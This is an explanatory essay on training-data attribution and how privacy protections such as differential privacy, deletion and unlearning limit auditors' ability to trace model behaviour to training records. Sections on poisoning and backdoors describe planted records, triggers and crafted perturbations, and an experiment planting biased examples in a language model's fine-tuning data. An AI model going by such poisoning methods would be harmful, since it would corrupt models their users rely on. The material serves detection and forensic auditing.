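# When privacy protections for training data obstruct the auditing of model behavior

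## How auditors use training data, and how privacy protections change it

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training records contributed to a particular behavior of a machine-learning model. Developers use it to find mislabeled or malicious data and to investigate failures, and it could also help decide who deserves credit or payment for what a model produces. It relies on the records themselves, saved copies of the model from the training run, and the effect each record had on the finished model. Privacy protections affect this same evidence. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. Encrypted training allows a model to be trained on records that nobody can read. Deletion erases the stored records after training, and machine unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

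An auditor here is anyone who examines a model after training, from the developer's own staff to a court. Auditors have access to different information, so a protection that blocks one auditor's work may barely affect another's.

A model with a single adjustable number is enough to show how most of this works. Suppose its training data consists of four records, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The number, θ, is the model's prediction for every case. Its loss on a record z, which measures its error on that record, is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the value that minimizes the average loss. That value is the mean of the records, 4. A large language model has billions of such numbers, called parameters, but its developers also train it by reducing a loss.

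### Which records caused this behavior?

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had not been there. This change is the record's leave-one-out effect. In the toy model, removing the 10 and retraining moves the mean from 4 to 2, a drop of 2. No other record has as large an effect. Removing the 1, for instance, moves the mean only from 4 to 5.

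For a real model this means one complete retraining per record, which nobody can afford with millions of records. Koh and Liang therefore borrowed the influence function from statistics. For a training record z and a case q that the auditor wants to explain, it reads

I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training record z, a list of how fast that loss rises as each parameter rises. It measures how hard the record pulls on the parameters, and in which direction. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss over all the records, and it measures how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts the pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger where they are held less firmly. The gradient on the left converts that change into a change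 in the loss on q. A positive result means that giving z more weight would make the model worse on q. Each of the n records has a weight of 1/n, so multiplying the result by −1/n estimates how removing z would change the loss on q.

In the toy model, the gradient for the record 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1. Removing the record should therefore shift the mean by −6/4, or −1.5, to 2.5. The exact shift is −6/3, or −2, which gives a mean of 2. The estimate is off because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, and removing one record in four is a large change. With a thousand records, the denominators would be 1,000 and 999, and the gap would hardly matter. If a new case has a true value of 1, its gradient is 3, so the influence of the 10 on it is −(3)(−6) = 18. Removing the 10 should then lower the loss on the new case by 18/4 = 4.5, but the loss actually falls by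 4.

These estimates were accurate for simple models. Koh and Liang found that they closely matched the results of actual retraining for a logistic regression that recognized handwritten digits. But the derivation assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Retraining a neural network also produces a slightly different model each time, which makes the leave-one-out effect itself harder to measure.

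Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how much this matters for small language models. They trained pairs of models, one on a full body of text and the other on the same text without any sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had presumably taught it, so a good method should rank them high. On average, the high-ranking examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the pattern or fact. An auditor should therefore treat such a ranking as a list of leads rather than as proof.

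Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method that does without the curvature. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which moves the parameters against the gradient of a few records, and developers usually save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at intervals along the way. TracIn goes back through the checkpoints and adds up

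TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ the size of the training steps around it. The dot is an inner product, positive when the two gradients point the same way. In that case a step that lowers the loss on the training record also lowers it on q, and Garima and colleagues call the record a proponent of the prediction. A record with a negative score is an opponent. The sign runs opposite to Koh and Liang's, where positive means harmful.

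Suppose the toy model starts at θ = 0 and finishes at 4, with a checkpoint at each end and a step size of 0.1. For the new case with true value 1, the record 10 scores 0.1 × (−10)(−1) = +1 at the first checkpoint, where both values are above θ and pull it upward. At the second, it scores 0.1 × (−6)(3) = −1.8. The total is −0.8, so the record is an opponent, but an auditor who had only the first checkpoint would have called it a proponent.

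Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on an image classifier after giving a tenth of the training images wrong labels. They ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss, and the top fifth of the list held more than 80 percent of the mislabeled images. The top fifth of a ranking by influence functions, which took too much computation to apply beyond the network's last layer, held less than half. They also argued that leave-one-out tests can miss influence, because removing one of several near-copies of a record may change nothing even though the copies together shaped the prediction. TracIn assigns each copy a share of the influence. It requires the training records, the checkpoints and the ability to compute gradients, which already rules out many auditors.

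### Planted records

Some of the records an auditor most wants to find are harmful ones that someone planted deliberately, which is called poisoning. The 10 would be a crude example if its contributor had wanted to push the mean up. Real poisoned records can be much harder to spot. Koh and Liang used influence functions in reverse to find the small changes to training images that would do the most damage. The altered images looked the same to a human eye, but training on them flipped the model's predictions on test images.

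A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a prompt or a small mark on a photograph. The toy model takes no input, so it cannot have one. Ordinary testing usually misses a backdoor because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. Once someone has seen the misbehavior, forensic traceback is the task of finding the records or contributors that caused it. Attribution scores are one way to do this.

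### What a model gives away, and how differential privacy limits it

The traces of training data that help an auditor also help an attacker uncover private records. Anyone who knows that three of the four records are 1, 2 and 3, and who sees the published mean of 4, can work out that the fourth is 10. A weaker attack is membership inference, which *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) defines as trying to infer whether a given example was in the training data. Auditors can use it too, for instance when a writer suspects that a company trained on her book. A failed attempt does little to show that the book wasn't used, because a stronger attack might have succeeded, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) points out.

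Differential privacy replaces the guesswork about attacks with a guarantee. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

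"Differ in one record" commonly means either that one dataset has a record the other lacks (add/remove) or that one record has a different value in each (replace-one). A replacement amounts to a removal and an addition, so a guarantee of ε under add/remove is only a guarantee of 2ε under replace-one. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) attacked privately trained models and told two versions of a record apart more reliably than the add/remove figure would suggest, but within the limit set by the replace-one figure.

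Analysts usually meet the guarantee by adding noise. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) proved that the noise can be proportional to the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. Noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, is enough if its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε.

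The mean of four numbers of any size has no such limit, so the curator of the toy data first has to clip the records to a range, say 0 to 5. The 10 becomes a 5 and the mean becomes 2.75. Removing that record now lowers the mean to 2, a change of 0.75 instead of 2. Under the replace-one definition, one record can change the sum by at most 5 and the mean by at most 1.25. For ε = 1, the Laplace noise then has a scale of 1.25 and a standard deviation of √2 times that, about 1.77, which is more than twice the 0.75 change it has to hide. Swapping the 10 for a 2 also moves the clipped mean from 2.75 to 2, so the guarantee covers this difference. Someone who sees one noisy mean and has to guess which of those two datasets produced it will be right at best about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

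No analysis of the published number alone can undo this. Dwork and colleagues proved that anything computed only from a private output is just as private, and this applies to auditors too. It does not apply to someone who also holds the records, because they have more than the output to work from.

Differential privacy's guarantee has two limits that matter for an audit. First, it hides individuals but leaves general patterns visible. A study can still show that smoking is associated with lung disease, whether or not a given smoker took part. Second, it weakens as the group of records it has to hide grows. A procedure with ε = 1 for one record guarantees only ε = 50 for a group of fifty, which is practically no protection, so a poisoner who contributes many records is much less protected than a person who contributes one.

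Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency, which published guidelines in 2025 to help buyers judge what vendors promise. For neural networks the standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of ordinary step-by-step training. As Abadi and colleagues set it out, each step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
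2. Compute the gradient g for each record separately.
3. Clip it: replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that no gradient is longer than a chosen limit C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the parameters a small distance against the result.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running account, from which the final ε and δ follow.

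Clipping limits the gradients, just as the range 0 to 5 limited the records. With C = 3 and no noise, the toy model settles at 3 instead of 4, because the gradient from the record of 10 is capped at 3. The result would be the same if that record were ten million. The accounting matters because every step leaks a little information about the data. In one of Abadi and colleagues' examples, with 10,000 steps that each used 1 percent of the data, their method of adding up this leakage gave an ε of about 1.26, while an older method gave 9.34.

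### Deletion and unlearning

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts, but the demand for privacy often comes later, when someone asks a company to erase their data. Plain data deletion removes the stored record without changing the model. If the curator deletes the 10 from the file, the model still predicts 4.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove records' influence from the model too. The records to unlearn form the forget set, and the others form the retain set. Exact unlearning produces the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch, which takes the toy model to 2. To reduce the computation, *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced sharded training, which trains separate models on separate portions of the data and combines their answers. If one part of the toy model learns from 1 and 2 and the other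 from 3 and 10, their means are 1.5 and 6.5, which average to 4. To forget the 10, the developer retrains only the second part, which becomes 3, and the average falls to 2.25. This is exactly what sharded training would have given without the 10, but it differs from the 2 that ordinary training would have given.

Even this is seldom possible with large models, so most methods are approximate. They adjust the trained model until it is close, by some stated measure, to the one retraining would have produced. One such method, subtracting the influence estimate, would take the toy model to 2.5. Another common method, described in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), is gradient ascent, which runs training backward on the forget set so that the loss on it rises. From θ = 4, one backward step of size ⅓ on the record 10 gives 2, the value retraining would give. A step of size 1 gives −2. The method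 itself doesn't indicate when to stop, which is why some versions keep training on the retain set at the same time.

A model can successfully unlearn a record and still predict it correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that unlearning, as formally defined, removes only the effect of having trained on the forgotten records. Once the model has unlearned the 10, unlearning the 2 as well leaves 1 and 3. Their mean is still 2, so the model, which predicts the mean, still predicts the forgotten record perfectly.

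### Three auditors, and three ways to obstruct them

What an auditor can do with all this depends first on access.

Outside auditors have only the model. Some can only query it, which Ferry and colleagues call black-box access, while others can inspect its parameters, which is white-box access. Both kinds of auditor can document what the model does and try membership inference, but they cannot score records they don't have. For example, a model that predicts the average of its training records would output 4 for the records 1, 2, 3 and 10 and also for 4, 4, 4 and 4, so an auditor couldn't tell from the prediction how well it fits each record.

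An inside auditor has the training data and the checkpoints, and is usually employed or invited by the developer. This auditor can use influence functions and TracIn, and can also retrain the model without a suspect record if the budget allows.

An auditor with legal powers, such as a court or a regulator, may start with no more than the outsider has, but it can order the developer to hand over data, logs and checkpoints. It cannot obtain anything the developer no longer holds. If the 10 is gone from the file, the court receives 1, 2 and 3 along with a model that predicts 4. Simple arithmetic would reveal the missing record in this toy case, but not in a neural network with billions of parameters.

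A protection can obstruct these auditors by shrinking a record's effect, as clipping and noise do. This affects even the inside auditor, who can retrain without the 10 records and find a difference of 0.75, smaller than the noise of 1.77. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) notes that attribution measures the per-record effects that differential privacy limits, so the two may conflict in principle.

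Encrypted training obstructs an audit by withholding the training data, and deletion does so by removing it. The data may still affect the model as much as it would have without these protections, but the auditor can't compare the model's behavior with the data. An auditor inside the company is then in roughly the same position as one outside it.

Unlearning changes the model, so the behavior that prompted an audit may be gone by the time anyone looks, unless someone kept the earlier version. The remaining behavior may also be hard to explain from the data. For example, after approximately unlearning one record, a toy model has a value of 2.5, which is not the mean of either the original four records or the remaining three.

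## A 2023 theorem that private models hide influential records

In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) formalized the apparent conflict between attribution and differential privacy in a theorem that a model becomes less "instance-interpretable" as it becomes more private, and vice versa. They asked whether a multilingual language model could be private, equally good in every language and explainable from its training data, all at once. They concluded that privacy and fairness between languages are compatible, but that "training data influence methods will fail for such models." If they are right, even an auditor with the records, the checkpoints and a budget for retraining can do little with a private model, but the theorem proves something weaker than this.

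### The definitions and the proof

Both definitions treat training as a random procedure. M(D) is the model that a training run on the dataset D produces, and Y is an outcome the auditor cares about, such as the model answering "yes" to a certain question. P(M(D) ∈ Y) is the share of training runs that produce that outcome.

For privacy, Rust and Søgaard use the standard definition with δ = 0 and call its other parameter ε_p.

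Their definition of interpretability compares two leave-one-out effects. Let x₁ be the record with the largest effect and x₂ any other record. The model is ε_i-instance-interpretable if

P(M(D) ∈ Y) − P(M(D∖x₁) ∈ Y) > exp(ε_i) · [P(M(D) ∈ Y) − P(M(D∖x₂) ∈ Y)]

The left side is the effect of the top record, and the bracket is the effect of the other record, so exp(ε_i) sets how many times larger the top record's effect must be. With ε_i = 0, it only has to be larger than every other record's. With ε_i = 4.6, it has to be about a hundred times as large. An auditor would prefer a large ratio, because one record that clearly stands out is easier to act on than a thousand with nearly equal effects.

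The definition has some odd consequences. If the top record appears twice in the data, neither copy has a larger effect than the other, so the model fails the definition. The inequality also can't hold for both an outcome and its opposite, because swapping "yes" for "no" reverses the sign of both effects. It only makes sense for a particular outcome that the top record makes more likely.

In the proof, p is the probability of the outcome with all the records, p₁ is the probability without the top record, and p₂ is the probability without the runner-up.

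1. Privacy means that p ≤ exp(ε_p) · p₁, so exp(ε_p) ≥ p/p₁.
2. Interpretability means that p − p₁ > exp(ε_i) · (p − p₂).
3. Adding p₁ to both sides gives p > exp(ε_i) · (p − p₂) + p₁.
4. Dividing by p₁ gives p/p₁ > exp(ε_i) · (p − p₂)/p₁ + 1.
5. Since exp(ε_p) is at least p/p₁, it follows that exp(ε_p) > exp(ε_i) · (p − p₂)/p₁ + 1.

Rust and Søgaard conclude from the last line that ε_p must rise when ε_i rises. The algebra is correct, but this conclusion assumes that everything else on the right-hand side stays the same. The term p − p₂ is the runner-up's effect, and it can shrink as the lead grows.

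Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, or 0.49 without the most influential record and 0.4999 without the second most influential. The effects are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the first record has 100 times the influence of the second. The last line of the proof multiplies this ratio by the smaller effect, which gives 0.01 again. It then requires exp(ε_p) to be about 0.01/0.49 + 1, or 1.02, which means an ε of about 0.02. That is far stricter privacy than developers normally attempt. If the second record's effect were 0.000001, the ratio would be 10,000, but the required ε would be the same.

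A simple program can have these numbers. It answers "yes" with probability 0.4899, plus 0.01 if record A is in the data and 0.0001 if record B is. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of either answer by at most about 2 percent of its value, so the program is differentially private with an ε of about 0.02. Record A still has 100 times the influence of record B.

Differential privacy limits the size of effects but does not constrain their ranking. The theorem limits the lead over a runner-up only if the runner-up's effect is fixed. If that effect were 0.005, an ε of 0.02 would limit the lead to about 2. But the definition of privacy allows the runner-up's effect to be smaller, which would allow a larger lead.

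Clipping, which private training normally uses, can still narrow the lead. In the toy model from the previous section, removing the record 10 lowers the mean by 2, and removing the runner-up, 1, raises it by 1. After the curator clips the records to the range from 0 to 5, the same removals change the mean by 0.75 and 0.58. The ratio between the two effects falls from 2 to about 1.3, though the four records keep the same order of influence. The added noise averages out to zero over many runs, so it doesn't reduce the lead further, but it makes every effect harder to see.

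### What the cap costs an auditor who retrains

An inside auditor could try to measure the 0.01 effect by training one set of models with the top record and another without it, then comparing the share of each set that answers "yes". With n models in each set, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 0.71/√n. A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error, so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 19,000 models in each set.

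Even then the auditor would miss the effect about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Finding it four times out of five takes about 39,000 models in each set. The runner-up's effect is a hundred times smaller, so finding it even half the time takes 10,000 times as many models, or about 190 million in each set. Extracting more information from each model would hardly help, because with ε = 0.02, the rate of "yes" answers on any yes-or-no test of a single model can differ by at most about 0.01 between the two sets.

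This last point is an instance of a general reading of differential privacy, as a limit on statistical tests. A membership inference test can make two errors: it can raise a false alarm about a record that was absent, or miss a record that was present. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits Wasserman and Zhou (2010) and Kairouz and colleagues (2015) with restating the guarantee in terms of these two errors:

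detection rate ≤ e^ε · (false-alarm rate) + δ

The same holds with the two datasets swapped, so the share of absent records that the test correctly clears is at most e^ε times the miss rate, plus δ. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) states that if one of the two error rates is multiplied by e^ε, their sum must be at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee rules out almost any useful test at ε = 1, but almost none at ε = 4. If we ignore δ and the auditor accepts 5 percent false alarms, the detection rate at ε = 1 can't exceed 2.72 × 5 percent, or about 14 percent. Flagging 5 percent of records at random would detect 5 percent. At ε = 4, the same formula gives 273 percent, which is no limit, so the limit comes from the version with present and absent records swapped. The test clears 95 percent of absent records, so it must miss at least 95/54.6 percent, or 1.7 percent,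 of those that were present, which caps the detection rate at about 98 percent.

These caps describe the worst case, and actual tests often fall well below them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which explains the guarantees behind the 2020 US census, gives the example of a program that reports whether a person has cancer but sometimes flips the answer at random. If one report has ε = 1, two independent reports together have ε = 2. But about 39 percent of the time the two reports contradict each other and so reveal nothing about whether the person has cancer.

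Retraining can also help an auditor, because ε adds up over reports. Each model's guarantee covers someone who sees only that model. If an inside auditor trains ten private models on the same data, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 10, which puts practically no cap on detection. The auditor would have to keep the models in-house, because publishing all ten would weaken the protection for everyone in the data.

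If no test can tell models trained with a record from models trained without it, leaving that record out would have made no noticeable difference, so a low cap doesn't mean that a large effect is hidden in the model. An auditor who reports that no single record caused the behavior is right, but the cause may still be a group of records, which differential privacy protects much less.

Rust and Søgaard describe such a case in a footnote. A model trained on the same text in several languages might reveal a social security number that appears in every version. Differential privacy would then stop an attacker from working out which version the number had leaked from, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the number secret. Similarly, an auditor could see what the model had learned but not which version it had learned it from.

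### The experiments with a multilingual model

Rust and Søgaard also tested private training on XLM-R Base, a language model with about 277 million parameters that had already been trained on text in 100 languages. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller dataset, for two tasks. In one, the model labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. In the other, called natural language inference, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used a version of DP-SGD with ε set to 1, 3, 8, 15 and 30, and also trained without privacy. The privacy guarantee covered only the fine-tuning data.

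The training data consisted of the same sentences in seven languages, and the tests used seven other languages. The table shows average test accuracy and the cap on detection, which is calculated from the two inequalities above with δ ignored.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate at 5% false alarms | Accuracy, word labeling | Accuracy, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 68.9% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 78.4% | 49.7% |
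| 8 | over 99.9% | 80.2% | 56.1% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 80.8% | 60.3% |
| No privacy | no cap | 82.7% | 67.8% |

The guarantee itself severely limits a test only at ε = 1. At that level the inference model had learned almost nothing, since its accuracy was close to the one-third expected from guessing among three answers. From ε = 8 upward, the guarantee allows almost any effect, so any change in how influence spreads must come from how clipping and noise affect training.

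To measure influence, Rust and Søgaard calculated TracIn scores for 1,000 training examples using the last three checkpoints of each model. They then introduced a measure called influence uniformity. For each language version of a sentence, they converted its TracIn scores for all seven versions into shares that add up to 1 and measured how even the shares were. They then averaged the results over the seven versions. A score of 1 means that every version influences every other equally, so an auditor couldn't tell which one mattered most.

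Rust and Søgaard read the theorem as predicting that influence becomes steadily more concentrated as privacy is relaxed. In their results, influence was most concentrated at medium levels of privacy. It was more even in the most private models, which performed badly, and in the models without privacy, which performed best. They found the same pattern with a second model, multilingual BERT, for which they also tried ε = 0.5 and 0.7. They described the relationship as non-linear and took the results as support for the theorem, even though concentration fell between medium privacy and no privacy, where their reading of the theorem predicts a rise.

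The paper gives a plausible explanation for the non-private end. A good multilingual model represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way, so the two have similar gradients and similar influence. In the paper's data, influence was more even in models that were better at matching sentences with their translations. But this explanation concerns near-copies of a record, which would make attribution harder even without any privacy protection.

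The experiments are also a weak test of the theorem because they measure influence uniformity across translations of a single sentence, whereas the theorem compares the top record with every other record. A planted record could stand out from the rest of the dataset and still share its influence evenly with its translations.

The uniformity score also depends on the overall size of the TracIn scores, not just their relative sizes. It converts them into shares with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 73 and 27 percent. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become 50.2 and 49.8 percent, although the first is still twice the second. Shrinking all the scores therefore makes influence look more even. A model that fits its training data well has small gradients, so this could account for some of the evenness at the non-private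 end. Rust and Søgaard don't separate this possibility from a real change in how influence spreads.

### Defining influence over many training runs

Rust and Søgaard's definition is about probabilities over many training runs, but TracIn follows one run at a time. Two later papers brought the definition and the measurement closer together. The first, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, presented at the NeurIPS conference), starts from the fact that training twice on the same data gives two different models. It defines a record's influence as the difference between the distribution of results from many runs with the record and the distribution from many runs without it.

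This leaves open how to measure the difference. One option is to compare the averages, as in the example with 0.50 and 0.49. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to be shifted and reshaped to match the other. In a small curve-fitting example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one data point had the largest effect on the average prediction, while another had the largest effect by Wasserstein distance because removing it made the predictions much more scattered. In two other experiments, they ranked groups of training records by both measures, and only about half of the top tenth by one measure was also in the top tenth by the other. An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as influence before asking whether privacy has changed the ranking.

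Their work also shows that the effects of removing an example can be hard to see even in models with no privacy protection, which puts the 19,000 retrainings in context. They trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete and tested the removal of four training examples, one at a time, with 500 random seeds each. In individual runs, the predicted and actual results of removing an example showed almost no correlation. After averaging over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90 percent. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy," and differential privacy adds more noise.

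However, auditors may not need to retrain separately for every suspect record. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions can turn a sample of models trained on all the data into an approximate sample of models trained without a given record. The auditor still has to train many models, but can reuse the same ones for every record. The proof doesn't assume, as Koh and Liang's derivation did, that the loss has a single lowest point, which may help explain why influence functions often work for neural networks.

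The second paper, *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026), borrows its definition of influence from differential privacy. It measures the influence of a set of records by how easily a test could tell training runs that included the records from runs that left them out. A curve called a trade-off function expresses this by giving the test's lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. The paper calls this measure f-influence, after f-differential privacy, a version of the privacy guarantee that uses the same kind of curve.

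They use the curve because a single average can hide important differences. Suppose removing one record always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing another raises it by 1 percent in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer would do better to remove the first record if they plan to retrain once, and the second if they plan to train many models and keep the best.

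Curves like these can cross, in which case neither record is clearly more influential. Panda and colleagues show that this problem largely disappears when training consists of many similar small steps. As the influences accumulate, the curve approaches the one for telling apart two bell curves of equal width. That curve is described by a single number, μ, which is the distance between the centers of the bell curves in standard deviations. When μ = 1, the best test with a 5 percent false alarm rate detects 26 percent of the runs that differ. Records can then be ranked by μ, and its sign shows the direction of the effect.

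A privacy guarantee and a record's influence can now be compared on the same scale. For example, the cap of 14 percent at ε = 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.55 at the same false-alarm rate. Differential privacy limits the worst case over all possible datasets, while f-influence describes particular records in a particular dataset. Every record's true f-influence must therefore stay below the limit, but some records can still be far more influential than others.

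Measuring f-influence directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times, so Panda and colleagues estimate it during training. At each checkpoint, they compare the gradient for the case being explained with gradients from two batches of training data, one that includes the suspect records and one that doesn't. The more clearly the two sets of comparisons differ during training, the higher the estimated influence. The result is an approximation because the model trains on the suspect records throughout.

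They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on a standard set of instructions and answers. They added 50 examples that portrayed Joe Biden negatively and 50 that portrayed abortion negatively. The top fifth of their ranking contained more than 60 percent of the planted examples about Biden, compared with 44 percent for LESS, a variant of TracIn adapted to language models. Over the whole dataset, their scores also varied 64 percent less between training runs. One planted example, a story about Biden's childhood, was only slightly negative. LESS, which averages over the checkpoints, missed it, but the new method ranked it in the top 10 percent because it stood out strongly at a few checkpoints.

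Neither of the two papers tested models trained with differential privacy. Their definitions let researchers ask separately whether privacy shrinks the effects of training records and whether it changes their order. A 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, looked at what happens to attribution scores in practice.

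## Attribution scores from an image classifier trained with and without privacy

Fu and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network, with three convolutional layers and about 600,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with and without the noise that differential privacy requires. They then compared which training images ranked as most influential. Only about half of the top 100 images appeared in both rankings, but a search for mislabeled images worked almost as well with privacy as without it.

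### The two scores

One of their scores was TracIn, which compares gradients at the saved checkpoints. The other comes from Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It averages how much a player adds to every possible smaller team. Applied to training data, it normally requires retraining on a great many subsets. Wang and colleagues apply it to single training steps instead, and ask how the step would have changed the loss on a case q if it had used only some of the records in its batch. For small steps, the average has a simple approximation. With the sign arranged as in TracIn, so that a positive score means the record lowered the loss, each step adds

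η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ) − (η²/2) ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H_q Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ, θ)

The part before the minus sign is TracIn for that step. The rest corrects for the effect of the other records in the batch. H_q is the curvature of the loss on q alone, and the sum runs over the batch.

The toy model shows why a correction might be necessary. If it starts at 0 and takes one step of size 0.1 against the sum of all four gradients, −16, it lands on 1.6. For a new case with a true value of 1, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.18, a drop of 0.32. TracIn gives record 10 a score of 1 and the four records a total of 1.6, five times the actual drop, because it does not account for the records together pushing the model past the target. The correction for record 10 is 0.005 × (−10) × (−16) = 0.8, which leaves 0.2. The corrected scores for records 1, 2, 3 and 10 are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.2, which add up to exactly 0.32.

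Real training steps produce smaller errors than this one. When Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model, the uncorrected formula generally came within 10 percent of the true change in loss at each step, and the corrected formula within 4 percent.

### Half of the top 100 changed

For each test image in a random sample, Fu and colleagues ranked all the training images by both scores, kept the top 100, and counted how many were also in the top 100 for a model trained without noise. They also clipped the gradients in the noise-free model to match the training settings, so the comparison does not measure how clipping affects the ranking.

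| ε | Noise multiplier σ | Overlap, TracIn | Overlap, second-order in-run Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.5 | 52.2% | 39.3% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 46.1% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 47.1% | 40.6% |

These lists overlap far more than random lists would. Two random lists of 100 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would share an image only about one time in five. Fu and colleagues still interpret the results as a loss caused by privacy, because even very weak privacy changed about half of the TracIn list.

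The overlap hardly depends on the amount of noise, which counts against this reading. From the top row to the bottom, the noise multiplier rises fivefold, while the TracIn overlap falls by 5 points and the Shapley overlap rises by 1. At ε = 68 the formal guarantee rules out practically nothing, so it can't be what changed half the list. Perhaps even a small disturbance changes the course of training, and the lists then differ about as much as they would between any two runs.

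Fu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to train two models without noise, using different random seeds, and compare their top 100s. If two such models shared 90 percent of their lists, the noise would have reduced TracIn's overlap by about 40 points, but if they shared only 50 percent, the reduction would be close to zero. The paper also gives no error bars, so the small differences between rows may be due to chance.

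The nearest substitute comes from *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021), which reports results for small networks trained without privacy to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and handwritten As from Bs. When only the random starting parameters changed, the top tenth of the TracIn ranking overlapped by 56 percent for the digits and 63 percent for the letters. When only the order of the training data changed, it overlapped by 79 and 70 percent. A top tenth is a much broader cutoff than the top 100 of 50,000, and telling two characters apart is easier than sorting photographs into ten categories. Two CIFAR-10 runs without privacy noise could plausibly overlap less than these networks did, in which case ordinary randomness would account for most or all of the apparent effect of privacy.

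Measuring the leave-one-out effect directly would not settle which list is right. In the same experiments, the top tenth by actual leave-one-out retraining overlapped by only 19 and 12 percent between different starting parameters, compared with 10 percent by chance. Panda and colleagues found that one image's influence score changed greatly when they swapped its place in the training order with another image of the same digit. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, concluded that attribution should be trusted only where a record influences a prediction consistently across runs, and found that such cases exist but are rare.

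Using overlap to judge attribution also has a more basic problem. Both scores describe a single training run, and two models can learn the same thing from different images. An auditor of a private model wants to know which records mattered to that model, and the top 100 images for its counterpart trained without noise don't establish that. A better test would be to remove the private model's top 100 images, retrain many times with the same privacy settings, and see whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing 100 random images.

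### Why the search for wrong labels still worked

The mislabeling test has known correct answers. Fu and colleagues gave 10 percent of the training images wrong labels and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, as Garima and colleagues had done. Both scores separated wrong labels from right ones very well after ordinary training and slightly less well after private training. Stronger noise made little further difference.

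Small changes in rank affect this task less than they affect matching a top 100. An image that slips from 90th place to 130th drops out of the top 100, but the same slip hardly matters in a search for thousands of mislabeled images. Two lists can also differ even when both are good. If 200 images supported a prediction about equally and each run picked 100 of them at random, the lists would overlap by 50 percent on average, although every image on both would be relevant.

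The scores also measure different things in the two tests. When a record is compared with itself, TracIn becomes

TracIn(z, z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖∇L(z, θᵢ)‖²

which depends only on the length of the record's gradient and not on its direction. An image with the wrong label doesn't fit what the model has learned, so its gradient is long in almost any reasonably accurate model, whichever path training took.

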